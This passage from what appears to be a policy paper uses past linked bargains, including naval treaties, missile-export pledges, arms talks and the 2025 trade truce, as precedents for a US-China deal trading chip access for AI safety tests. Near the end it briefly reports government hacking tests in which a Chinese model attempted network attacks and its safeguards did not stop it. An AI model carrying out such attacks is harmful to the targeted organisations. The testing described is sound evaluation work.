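The farm talks resemble a US-China AI deal even less, because Japan and most of the European governments were American allies and GATT panels could rule that a policy broke trade law. In Japan, such a ruling raised the chance of a major market opening by 66 percentage points, almost as much as a binding package did. The United States and China have no panel to rule on whether a laboratory tested its AI model honestly.

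### Warships and Pacific bases, 1921–1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than their legislatures wanted to pay for them. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, invited the naval powers to Washington and opened the conference in November by naming the ships each should scrap.

The resulting Five-Power Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American figure. The head of Japan's delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, settled for 60% on condition that the Americans and British built no stronger bases near Japan. Article 19 froze fortifications on Guam, in the Philippines, in Hong Kong and on Japan's outlying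 islands, including Taiwan, but did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

The freeze made the ratio more favorable to Japan. Naval planners of the time assumed that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. Japan lies about 3,400 nautical miles from Hawaii, so an American fleet that set out with a strength of 5 would arrive with about 3.3, against Japan's 3. With a fortified base at Guam or Manila, the American fleet could have fought at nearly full strength.

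The conference also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, which dated from 1902 and had forced American admirals to plan for a war against both. The Four-Power Treaty of December 1921 replaced it with a promise by Britain, Japan, the United States and France to consult one another about disputes in the Pacific. A third agreement, the Nine-Power Treaty, committed the powers to respect China's independence and keep its trade open to all.

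Each government gave up something it valued less than its partners did. Congress had shown little interest in paying for bases in the western Pacific, and in 1939, when the treaty no longer applied, the House still refused money for Guam. Britain was already unsure about its alliance with Japan, which annoyed both Washington and Canada. Japan accepted a ratio better than it could expect from an unlimited race against American industry. Hughes also had an advantage few negotiators have, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams. He knew Japan would accept 60% and could refuse to offer more.

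The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. It required each government to report the size of every replacement battleship to the others, and governments otherwise relied on naval attachés and the press. This was enough for battleships but worked less well for cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each. Japan built heavy cruisers well over that limit and reported them as compliant. The treaty also didn't cap the number of cruisers, so countries competed to build them until a conference in London set limits in 1930. A limit on the largest AI training runs could similarly push competition into smaller models or better algorithms.

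The agreements on China failed first. Japanese troops seized Manchuria in September 1931, in breach of the Nine-Power Treaty. In February 1932 Secretary of State Henry Stimson argued in a public letter to Senator William Borah that the treaties depended on one another. He wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines unfortified partly because of the promises about China. Stimson was claiming enforcement linkage, but the United States did not act on the claim. Leaving the naval treaty would have meant paying for a building race during the Depression, when the American fleet was already below its permitted strength.

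Japan ended the bargain after officers who had never accepted the 60% ratio gained control of its naval policy. On December 29, 1934, it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the ratio and the freeze on bases lapsed together at the end of 1936. R Street uses Japan's withdrawal to warn against formal limits, but the limits on battleships lasted 13 years, and the United States had two years' warning before they ended.

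The bargain worked as long as it did partly because bases and battleships both affected the balance of power in the western Pacific. Tests of Chinese chatbots and the conduct of American commanders have no such connection, so neither restraint in a military-civilian swap would make the other more valuable. Computing power and limits on dangerous models are much more closely linked, since a laboratory's chips determine which models it can train.

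### Satellites and reactors for export pledges, 1992–2003

In the 1990s, Washington offered China access to American technology in return for limits on Chinese companies' sales of missile and nuclear technology to other countries. This is the nearest precedent for a chips-for-safety deal. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2009), a report for Congress, names Pakistan, Iran and North Korea among the reported buyers.

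American satellite makers such as Hughes and Loral wanted to use cheap Chinese rockets, and Beijing wanted foreign currency and recognition as a commercial launch provider. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress barred satellite exports to China unless the president waived the ban case by case. China also wanted American nuclear reactors, but a 1985 agreement between the two governments on nuclear trade could not take effect until a president certified that China was not helping other countries build nuclear weapons.

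| When | What China promised | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1992 | To follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting states that restricts missile sales | Lifted sanctions it had imposed in 1991 over missile sales to Pakistan |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers | Lifted sanctions it had imposed in 1993, which had blocked satellite exports |
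| 1996–1997 | Not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors, and to start no new nuclear projects with Iran | Certified China in January 1998, which opened nuclear trade |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish export rules | Waived sanctions over past sales and agreed to resume work on satellite licenses |

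Each missile pledge closed a gap in the previous one. In 1992 the two sides disagreed about whether the guidelines covered the M-11, a Chinese missile that fell just short of 300 kilometers with a full warhead but could fly farther with a lighter one. The 1994 text settled this by judging missiles on what they were "inherently" able to do. But it covered only complete missiles, so Chinese companies could still sell parts and know-how until the 2000 pledge. Negotiators of a rule on open-weight models would face the same problem, since a company could keep its model's parameters private but publish the data and methods that another developer needs to copy it.

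Washington relied on its own intelligence to check the pledges, and it was slow to act on what it found. American officials suspected in the early 1990s that Pakistan had received M-11s, but the intelligence agencies did not say so publicly until September 1999. American law required severe sanctions for the sale of complete missiles, so a firm finding would have wrecked the policy of engagement and the satellite business. A president who trades chips for safety tests would have a similar reason to avoid examining the tests closely.

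The American side of the bargain also weakened. In March 1998, White House officials considered offering China more satellite launches and a general waiver if it joined the missile regime. Beijing said only that it would study the idea. By then Congress was investigating whether Loral and Hughes had helped China improve its rockets after failed launches, and it soon tightened the licensing rules and moved licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. The last presidential waiver was issued in 1998 for Loral's Chinasat-8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers Under U.S. Satellite Export Policy*. China made its broadest missile promise as the reward became less certain.

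On September 1, 2001, less than ten months after that promise, Washington sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan. Beijing denied the charge. The penalty stopped all satellite exports to China. Washington imposed new sanctions in September 2003. Unlike Stimson, the Bush administration punished a breach on one issue by withdrawing a benefit on another.

The punishment cost China business without giving Washington lasting leverage. China published its missile export rules in 2002, which suggests that it still wanted something from the bargain. But from 2005 its rockets were launching European satellites built without American parts, so an American license mattered less each year. Huawei could similarly reduce China's need for American chips if Washington kept withholding computing power.

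The nuclear exchange lasted longer than the missile one. Beijing dropped plans to sell Iran reactors and a uranium processing plant. The American company Westinghouse won a contract for four reactors in China in 2007, and the two governments replaced their 1985 agreement with a new one in 2015. One likely reason is that outsiders can see a reactor project more easily than a shipment of missile parts. The rewards were also spread over decades of construction and fuel supply, so China always had future benefits to lose. Outsiders could similarly see whether China was following a ban on publishing certain AI models, and access to rented computing power is also provided over time.

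### Rare earths for blacklist rules, October 2025

In October 2025, American officials traded an export control, though they had usually described such controls as security measures that they would not trade away. The Commerce Department had introduced the control, known as the affiliates rule, on September 29. It extended restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to any business that those companies at least half owned. The rule reached many subsidiaries, including Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple car chips owned by a blacklisted Chinese group.

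Ten days later Beijing widened its April controls on rare earths. These metals go into magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. The new rules would have required foreign manufacturers to get a Chinese license for products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. They also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

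After Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and each agreed to pause his newest measures for a year. Among several smaller exchanges, Washington halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, an opioid, and Beijing promised to act against exports of the chemicals used to make it. China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.

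The pauses were due to end in November 2026. Bessent announced on September 23 that the truce would run for another two months, and the formal extensions followed in November. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported the American extension. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported the last Chinese extension, which was announced on November 24.

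| Paused measure | Paused by | First expiry | Expiry as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, diamonds and battery technology | China | November 10, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |

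Most of the measures the two sides traded in Busan were new. The affiliates rule was about a month old, and many of the Chinese controls had not yet taken effect. The bargain mainly returned both countries to where they had stood in August. This gives some support to the worry that governments adopt controls to trade them away, though neither government has admitted doing so.

The ban on gallium and the other metals is an exception. Beijing imposed it in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its controls on advanced memory and chipmaking tools. In Busan, Beijing paused the ban in return for concessions on other things, even though Washington did not relax the chip controls that had provoked it. This suggests that Beijing does not always make relief from chip controls a condition of a deal, which is encouraging for a package that leaves chips out.

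Each government can check most of the truce by reading the other's regulations, and can check the purchases against trade figures. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its soybean pledge but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Compliance on export licenses is harder to judge because a delay may be deliberate obstruction or only slow processing. China's April 2025 controls on rare earths remain in force, and ABC News reported that after the Washington summit the White House was still working with Beijing to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels".

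Washington complained about these shortfalls but extended the truce. Beijing said the two-month extension would give both sides space to evaluate how the arrangement was working, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). China also let the truce continue through new disputes over AI. It extended the pause on gallium and the other metals eight days after the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips, although it had threatened countermeasures. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) described this extension as an effort to avoid escalation. The mild response to a partial breach kept a single dispute from ending the whole bargain, as could have happened under an all-or-nothing rule.

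Governments can renew a pause on a regulation every two months because the pause is easy to reverse. But a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to change how it tests and releases models, or to move its training to licensed data centers abroad, in return for a promise that might lapse in January. Bessent said the two sides were exploring a bigger deal instead of a series of smaller ones, but he did not commit to finishing it by the new deadline.

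## Linkages that blocked or ended negotiations

Rival governments have sometimes held up agreements they both wanted, or interrupted talks already under way, by linking them to other issues. Washington insisted on some of these links, and Moscow or Beijing on others.

### Arms talks and Soviet conduct, 1969–1979

Soviet leaders tried this kind of linkage before Richard Nixon did. In the last two years of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, they delayed talks on long-range nuclear weapons by tying them to settlements in the Middle East and Vietnam, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The two sides agreed in 1968 to begin the talks, but the plan fell through after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August.

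A week after taking office, Nixon said he wanted arms talks at a time that would promote progress on political problems such as the Middle East (Nixon, 1969, *The President's News Conference*). Privately, his administration put Vietnam first. In June 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that a major improvement in relations depended on ending the war and that there would be no summit without a settlement (Kissinger, 1969, *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin*).

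Dobrynin complained that the Americans "always seem to link things". He said Moscow had passed Washington's views to North Vietnam with a recommendation, but Hanoi thought it knew its own needs better. Kissinger pointed out that the Soviet Union supplied 85% of Hanoi's military equipment. Moscow could have cut those supplies, but China was competing for Hanoi's loyalty and might have gained from the cut.

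Washington withheld its offer of arms talks for several months, and the talks opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969. The Soviet Union was rapidly adding long-range missiles at the time, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, so the delay gave the Soviets more time for the buildup that Washington wanted to stop.

In 1970, Nixon began to want a summit for domestic political reasons, and Dobrynin stalled by raising issues of his own. Kissinger later wrote that the Soviets were "playing our game of 1969", according to the State Department's *U.S.-Soviet Summits, 1972-1979* (1985). Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972 without a settlement in Vietnam. Although he had ordered the mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, two weeks earlier, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still received him. Both governments had set the war aside to get an arms agreement.

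A narrower link helped produce that agreement. Moscow wanted to limit only missile defenses, which would have left it free to keep building missiles. Washington had a larger missile defense program planned and refused to limit it without a freeze on Soviet missiles. Kissinger proposed linking the two limits in January 1971, and the governments announced the framework on May 20. Each government could deliver its part and cared about the other's, because missile defenses affect how many missiles a country needs.

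The United States again linked arms control to Soviet conduct elsewhere after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev had signed a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, that June. After the invasion, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. The treaty already faced strong opposition in the Senate, so it might have failed even without the invasion.

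### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement in 1972 that promised Moscow most-favored-nation status, the tariff treatment that most American trading partners received. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wrote an amendment that withheld this status from communist countries that restricted emigration. Their main concern was Soviet Jews.

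Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had been pursuing the same goal through private diplomacy. By his account in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Jewish emigration rose from 400 in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973, and Moscow promised to raise it to 45,000. In October 1974, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, he wrote to Jackson that he had Soviet assurances emigration would rise "promptly from the 1973 level". Jackson replied publicly that he would treat 60,000 visas a year as the minimum.

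Eight days after Kissinger's letter, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed him a letter denying any such understanding. Moscow published it on December 18, while Congress was finishing the trade bill. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson* reports that congressional leaders pushed ahead anyway. In January 1975, Moscow rejected the trade agreement.

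People disagreed about why the Soviet Union rejected the trade agreement. Congress had also limited government-backed credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* puts Soviet hopes at up to $40 billion. JTA's *Jackson Disappointment Over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development* reports that Vanik denied the emigration condition had caused the rejection. More than 100 Soviet Jews also blamed the credit limit, in a letter described in JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*.

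The Soviet records suggest that both conditions mattered. Dobrynin (1974), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, complained about both the credit limit and interference in Soviet internal affairs. Kissinger seemed not to know about the credit limit. Jackson's aide later suggested raising it to $1 billion. Kissinger had warned Jackson that raising the limit might not satisfy Moscow if the rest of the law stayed the same, and Dobrynin (1975), in *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*, confirmed that he was right.

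According to Dobrynin's record of that January 1975 lunch, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller also advised Moscow not to increase emigration for the time being, to show Congress that the Soviet Union did not link emigration to trade. If the record is accurate, a law meant to help Soviet Jews leave had led the American government to ask Moscow not to let more of them go.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union |
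|---|---|
| 1968 | About 400 |
| 1973 | Almost 35,000 |
| 1975 | 13,221 |
| 1977 | 16,736 |
| 1979 | 51,320 |
| 1985 | 1,140 |
| 1986 | 914 |
| 1990 | 213,042 |

JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* gives the figures for 1975 and 1977, and its *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* gives those for 1979 to 1986. In his memoirs, Kissinger cited the fall after 1973 as evidence that the amendment had backfired. But the number of Soviet Jews reaching Israel, where most emigrants went, had already halved in 1974, from 33,477 to 16,816, before the amendment became law. The law therefore could not have caused that fall, though the fight in Congress may have contributed to it.

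Emigration then reached a new high in 1979, while the amendment was still in force. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* attributes this to Moscow's renewed interest in trade and other benefits from Washington. Because of the link, both countries lost the 1972 trade agreement, but the Soviet government could still use emigration to win favor. The link was also hard to remove. Congress did not stop applying the amendment to Russia until 2012, long after Russian Jews had become free to leave.

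### Missile cuts and missile defense, 1986–1987

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research program on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Moscow refused to settle other arms control issues unless Washington limited SDI. Arms control talks made no significant progress while the Soviets held to that link and Washington continued the program, according to the State Department's *Milestones*.

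Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They agreed on a formula for medium-range missiles, with none in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, and discussed deep cuts in long-range weapons. But Gorbachev would accept the cuts only as part of a package that confined U.S. work on space defenses to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

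In early February 1987, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, still insisted on the package, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). He told American visitors he doubted that the talks could achieve anything in Reagan's last two years. On February 28, Gorbachev took medium-range missiles out of the package. The announcement, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987), recalled American assurances that this would make an agreement easy and called it "a good opportunity to prove it by deeds."

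That day Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, told the American adviser Paul Nitze that only a few issues remained. One was whether Washington could convert its Pershing II missiles to a shorter range instead of destroying them. Nitze suggested a simpler treaty that would eliminate all medium-range missiles, including those carrying the 100 warheads each side was to keep. On March 3, Reagan (1987) said his government was preparing a detailed text. He and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, just over nine months after Gorbachev dropped the link. The treaty eliminated all medium-range missiles, as Nitze had suggested, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

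The INF Treaty achieved much less than Gorbachev had wanted. Savranskaya and Blanton describe it in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* as all that Moscow salvaged from its proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also gave up some leverage over SDI, since Washington could now get the missiles out of Europe without limiting the program.

Gorbachev kept the link between long-range weapons and space defenses, which the February announcement called "organic". Moscow dropped that link in 1989, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July 1991. Disputes over other issues, such as cruise missiles launched from ships, also slowed that treaty, so the link accounts for only part of the delay. Medium-range missiles were easier to separate from space defenses because removing them from Europe benefited both sides whatever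 happened to SDI.

### China's trade status and human rights, 1993–1994

China's most-favored-nation trade status also depended on yearly American renewal. In May 1993, President Clinton extended it for 12 months and made the next extension depend on "significant progress" in human rights (Clinton 1993, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). His order listed the improvements China would have to show by June 1994, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy*, which argued for separating trade status from human rights.

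China had more trade at stake. The Independent reported that it sold the United States about $31 billion of goods a year and bought about $8 billion. But Beijing said it would not make concessions under pressure, and police detained several dissidents shortly before Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in March 1994. Political freedoms at home affected the Communist Party's control. American companies were also pressing Clinton not to endanger their business in China, which gave Beijing reason to doubt that he would carry out the threat.

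Christopher reported that China had not made significant progress on human rights. On May 26, 1994, Clinton renewed China's trade status and announced that he was separating it from human rights (Clinton 1994, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He argued that contact with Americans would do more for human rights in the long run. Congress voted in 2000 to make the status permanent. Washington kept the trade but gave up its main means of pressure without getting the improvements it had asked for.

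Representative Chris Smith argues in *When Clinton Lost China* (2024) that Clinton's mistake was to drop the link, and that America "lost China" on that day. Beijing might have given way if it had believed that Clinton would revoke the status, so the failure of a threat it doubted, after only one year, does not prove Smith wrong. But revoking the status would also have hurt American importers and exporters, and Beijing might still have refused.

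### Talks suspended over Taiwan, 2022 and 2024

On August 5, 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taipei, China's Foreign Ministry canceled three kinds of military contact and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate and drug enforcement. Beijing was punishing Washington over Taiwan and did not ask for a better climate or military agreement. The move was in line with Wang Yi's warning that climate cooperation could not remain an "oasis".

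The suspension punished Joe Biden's administration for a visit it could not have prevented, because the speaker of the House does not take orders from the president. It also made military incidents harder to manage. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, after a suspension of about three months, and military contacts a year later. Washington did not change its Taiwan policy in return. The suspensions may still have had some effect, since the next House speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of flying to Taipei. But the large military exercises China held around Taiwan after Pelosi's visit probably mattered more than the missed climate meetings.

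In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round, in November 2023. China set no date for resuming, and the arms sales continued. When the two presidents affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, there were no regular expert talks that could have worked out what human control meant.

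### The Geneva AI meeting of May 2024

At the first government talks on AI, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings. Singer writes that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese officials wanted export controls lifted. The Brookings commentary instead describes military uses of AI as the focus of the meeting, so the intended subject is uncertain.

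Neither government published an offer to exchange looser export controls for a specific safety measure. The Geneva talks were therefore more a disagreement over the agenda than a failed negotiation, although Singer says a chips-for-safety deal was rejected that year. The delegates probably could not have agreed to such a deal anyway, because they were technical experts and diplomats, who do not decide which chips the United States sells.

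The two governments agreed on the 2026 dialogue and incident channel with chip controls off the agenda. Leaving chips out probably helped, but by then both governments had also seen from new models how dangerous AI-assisted hacking could be.

The choice of delegates could cause the same trouble again. In July 2026, there were rumors that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, to open the new dialogue. Brookings advised Washington to match his rank and also send people who understood the technology.

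### Why these links failed when others succeeded

| Link | Form of pressure | Main obstacle | What followed when it was dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better relations and a summit for Soviet help on Vietnam | Reward held back | Moscow had limited control over Hanoi | The 1972 summit and arms agreements |
| Trade status for Jewish emigration | Reward with public conditions | Moscow considered emigration an internal matter | The link stayed in law |
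| Missile cuts for limits on SDI | Reward held back | Reagan would not restrict SDI | The INF Treaty within ten months |
| Trade status for human rights in China | Penalty threatened | Beijing feared for its political control and doubted the threat | Trade continued, without the changes Washington had sought |
| Climate and military talks for restraint on Taiwan | Penalty imposed | Biden did not control Pelosi's travel | Most talks resumed, with no change in American policy |
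| AI safety talks for looser chip controls | Neither side published terms | The delegations could not decide chip policy | The 2026 dialogue and incident channel |

Both rewards and penalties failed in these cases, but penalties helped to produce some of the concluded bargains. Washington lifted sanctions in return for China's missile pledges in the 1990s, and both governments paused new trade measures in the 2025 truce. In both cases, the side imposing a penalty was ready to remove it for a specific concession that the other could make. China attached no such terms to its suspensions over Taiwan, and Beijing would not meet the terms of Clinton's threat.

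The cases differ more clearly in whether each government controlled what it had to deliver. Moscow could not make Hanoi settle, Kissinger could not make Congress accept his terms, and Biden could not stop Pelosi from visiting Taiwan. In the truce, each government could suspend its own regulations. The export pledges fall in between, since Beijing struggled to control its companies or chose not to, and Congress took away much of the reward.

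The best guide to whether a linkage would block negotiations is whether it demanded something the other government was unwilling to trade. The Soviet Union would not trade control over emigration, and China would not trade political control or Taiwan. Washington was willing to give up naval bases in 1922, since Congress had shown little interest in paying for them. Because it is easy to call something a core interest after a government has refused to give it up, it is better to judge its importance by how the government treated it beforehand.

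American presidents have differed on whether to bargain over missile defense. Nixon accepted limits on it in return for limits on Soviet missiles, while Reagan refused a similar exchange with Gorbachev in Reykjavik 14 years later. Nixon's program was already struggling for support in Congress and he might have lost it anyway, whereas Reagan believed in his. For AI, Bessent's insistence that American laboratories keep their lead suggests that a Chinese demand for the best chips would meet the same resistance Gorbachev did. A limited amount of rented computing power is more like Nixon's program, because Washington could supply some of it and still keep most of its advantage.

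Separating linked issues later helps only if one of them is worth settling alone. The INF Treaty was, so linkage had been holding up a deal that needed no concessions on other issues. The incident channel was also worth settling alone. Neither half of a military-civilian swap would be, so if that package stalled, there might be no part worth agreeing to separately.

These are famous cases that were not sampled systematically, so they cannot be used to estimate how often linkage fails. They also provide little evidence about links that negotiators proposed privately and then dropped.

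### When refusing a link loses a deal

Refusing a link can also prevent an agreement. If Nixon had accepted Moscow's December 1970 offer to limit missile defenses first, he would have given up his best means of getting a freeze on Soviet missiles. Similarly, Japan refused to make even a small concession on fish when negotiators had not tied fish to industrial goods. Clinton's reversal in 1994 left Washington with little to offer or threaten on human rights.

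Washington may have missed a similar opportunity in Geneva. If it had been willing to discuss a small easing of chip controls, Beijing might have sent people able to negotiate over safety, or at least agreed to meet again. Beijing might also have taken the concession and offered only more talks. Neither side tested the other with a specific proposal, so nobody can tell which would have happened.

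In 2026, Washington refused to discuss chips and still got a dialogue and a warning channel, both of which Beijing wanted for its own reasons. That is not evidence that Washington could also get limits on Chinese open-weight models without discussing chips, because Beijing wants those models used around the world.

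## Whether either side could trust the other to keep a linked deal

Good verification lets a government find out when the other side breaks a promise, but the government still has to decide how to respond. A deal between major powers has to be self-enforcing, and each side has to expect it to stay that way. An AI deal could fail to meet these conditions even if inspectors caught every breach.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

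On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. It was implicitly linked to trade. About a week before Xi's visit, Obama said he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship, and news reports described them as sanctions on Chinese companies.

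The American security company FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which tracks 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It attributes the decline to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the hackers may also have become stealthier, although a senior Justice Department official confirmed the company's findings.

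The agreement did not end the hacking. In the nine months after it, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye could not always tell whether these break-ins violated the agreement, because stolen navigation technology could serve an army or a manufacturer. By November 2018, a senior National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation.

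Washington had therefore found and announced the breach, but it imposed no sanctions for it at the time. The charges came less than three weeks after Trump and Xi had agreed to a truce in their trade war, which may be one reason. Trump's 2018 tariffs were partly a response to Chinese hacking, but they also covered many other complaints, so Beijing could not have escaped them just by stopping the hacking. In a CNAS commentary, Stokes and Remler call China's record on the agreement a reason for vigilance, but not for avoiding talks.

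### Concessions that cannot be taken back

A government can repeal a testing rule overnight, but it cannot recall chips it has delivered. If Washington delivered all the chips first, Beijing could keep them and drop the tests, and if Beijing had to complete its side first, Washington could then refuse to send the chips. Negotiators usually deal with this by dividing the exchange into steps, so that neither side ever has delivered much more than the other.

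Under the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on October 21, 1994, North Korea froze a small reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, an international consortium would build it two reactors less suited to making weapons and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea then had to admit inspectors fully before key nuclear parts for the new reactors arrived, send its used fuel abroad as the parts arrived, and dismantle the frozen plants before the second new reactor was finished.

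The steps protected Washington's largest concession. When the agreement collapsed, the consortium had only begun pouring concrete, and North Korea had received no key nuclear parts. But North Korea still had the used fuel, which held enough plutonium for several weapons, and could restart the frozen reactor. The steps also delayed one another. Inspectors needed three to four years, but North Korea did not have to let them start until much of the construction was complete. The first reactor was due in 2003, but by June 2002 observers did not expect the project to be complete until well after 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

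A chips-for-safety deal built on rented computing power could use shorter steps. The following schedule is an illustration.

| Step | China completes first | The United States then grants | What Washington could not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishes a rule requiring hacking tests before release, and registers laboratories that rent American chips abroad | Three-month licenses for the data centers they already use | Models trained in those three months |
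| 2 | Tests its next open-weight model, and American testers get the same result from the published copy | Six-month licenses | Models trained in those six months |
| 3 | Shows that it has held back or changed a model that failed | One-year licenses with more capacity | Models trained in that year |
| 4 | Completes a year without a disputed release | Yearly renewals, and a few chips sold in quarterly batches | The same, plus the chips delivered so far |

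Renting out computing capacity makes the concession easier to withdraw, but a laboratory would keep any model it had already trained. Only the third step requires Beijing to give up something it would rather keep, so Washington should grant little extra capacity before then.

The schedule also must not have a last step. If Washington promised a final delivery, China would have no reason to comply once it had arrived. Washington would foresee this and withhold the delivery, and China would then have no reason to complete the step before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Yearly license renewals avoid the problem because China would always have another license to lose.

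Carrying out a deal in steps offers much less protection against a single act that nobody can undo. If a Chinese company published a model that was very good at hacking, canceling the company's license would not remove the copies. The threat of canceling licenses would work only if they were worth more to Beijing every year than the release.

### A gap that keeps moving

A deal also has to last as the two countries' relative strength changes. A government will want better terms later if it expects to pull ahead, and will fear giving up its position now if it expects to fall behind.

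Suppose a linked deal brings Beijing benefits worth 4 a year, but Beijing must first spend 15 on moving its laboratories' training to licensed data centers. With the discount factor of 0.8 used earlier, the benefits of a permanent deal are worth 20, so Beijing would sign. Suppose instead that Beijing expects the American lead to grow and Washington to use that lead after two years to cut the annual benefit to 2. The benefits are then worth 13.6, less than the 15 Beijing must spend, so it would refuse. Washington could promise not to reopen the terms, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

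Estimates in 2026 differed on how large the gap between American and Chinese AI models was, and on which country led. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see.

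Hacking tests a week later gave a different picture. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American testing institutes in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so in about 20. But it completed the network attack once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, had reached only step 11.

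By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, the smallest on record. The outlook changed again in late November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited sources who said that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad.

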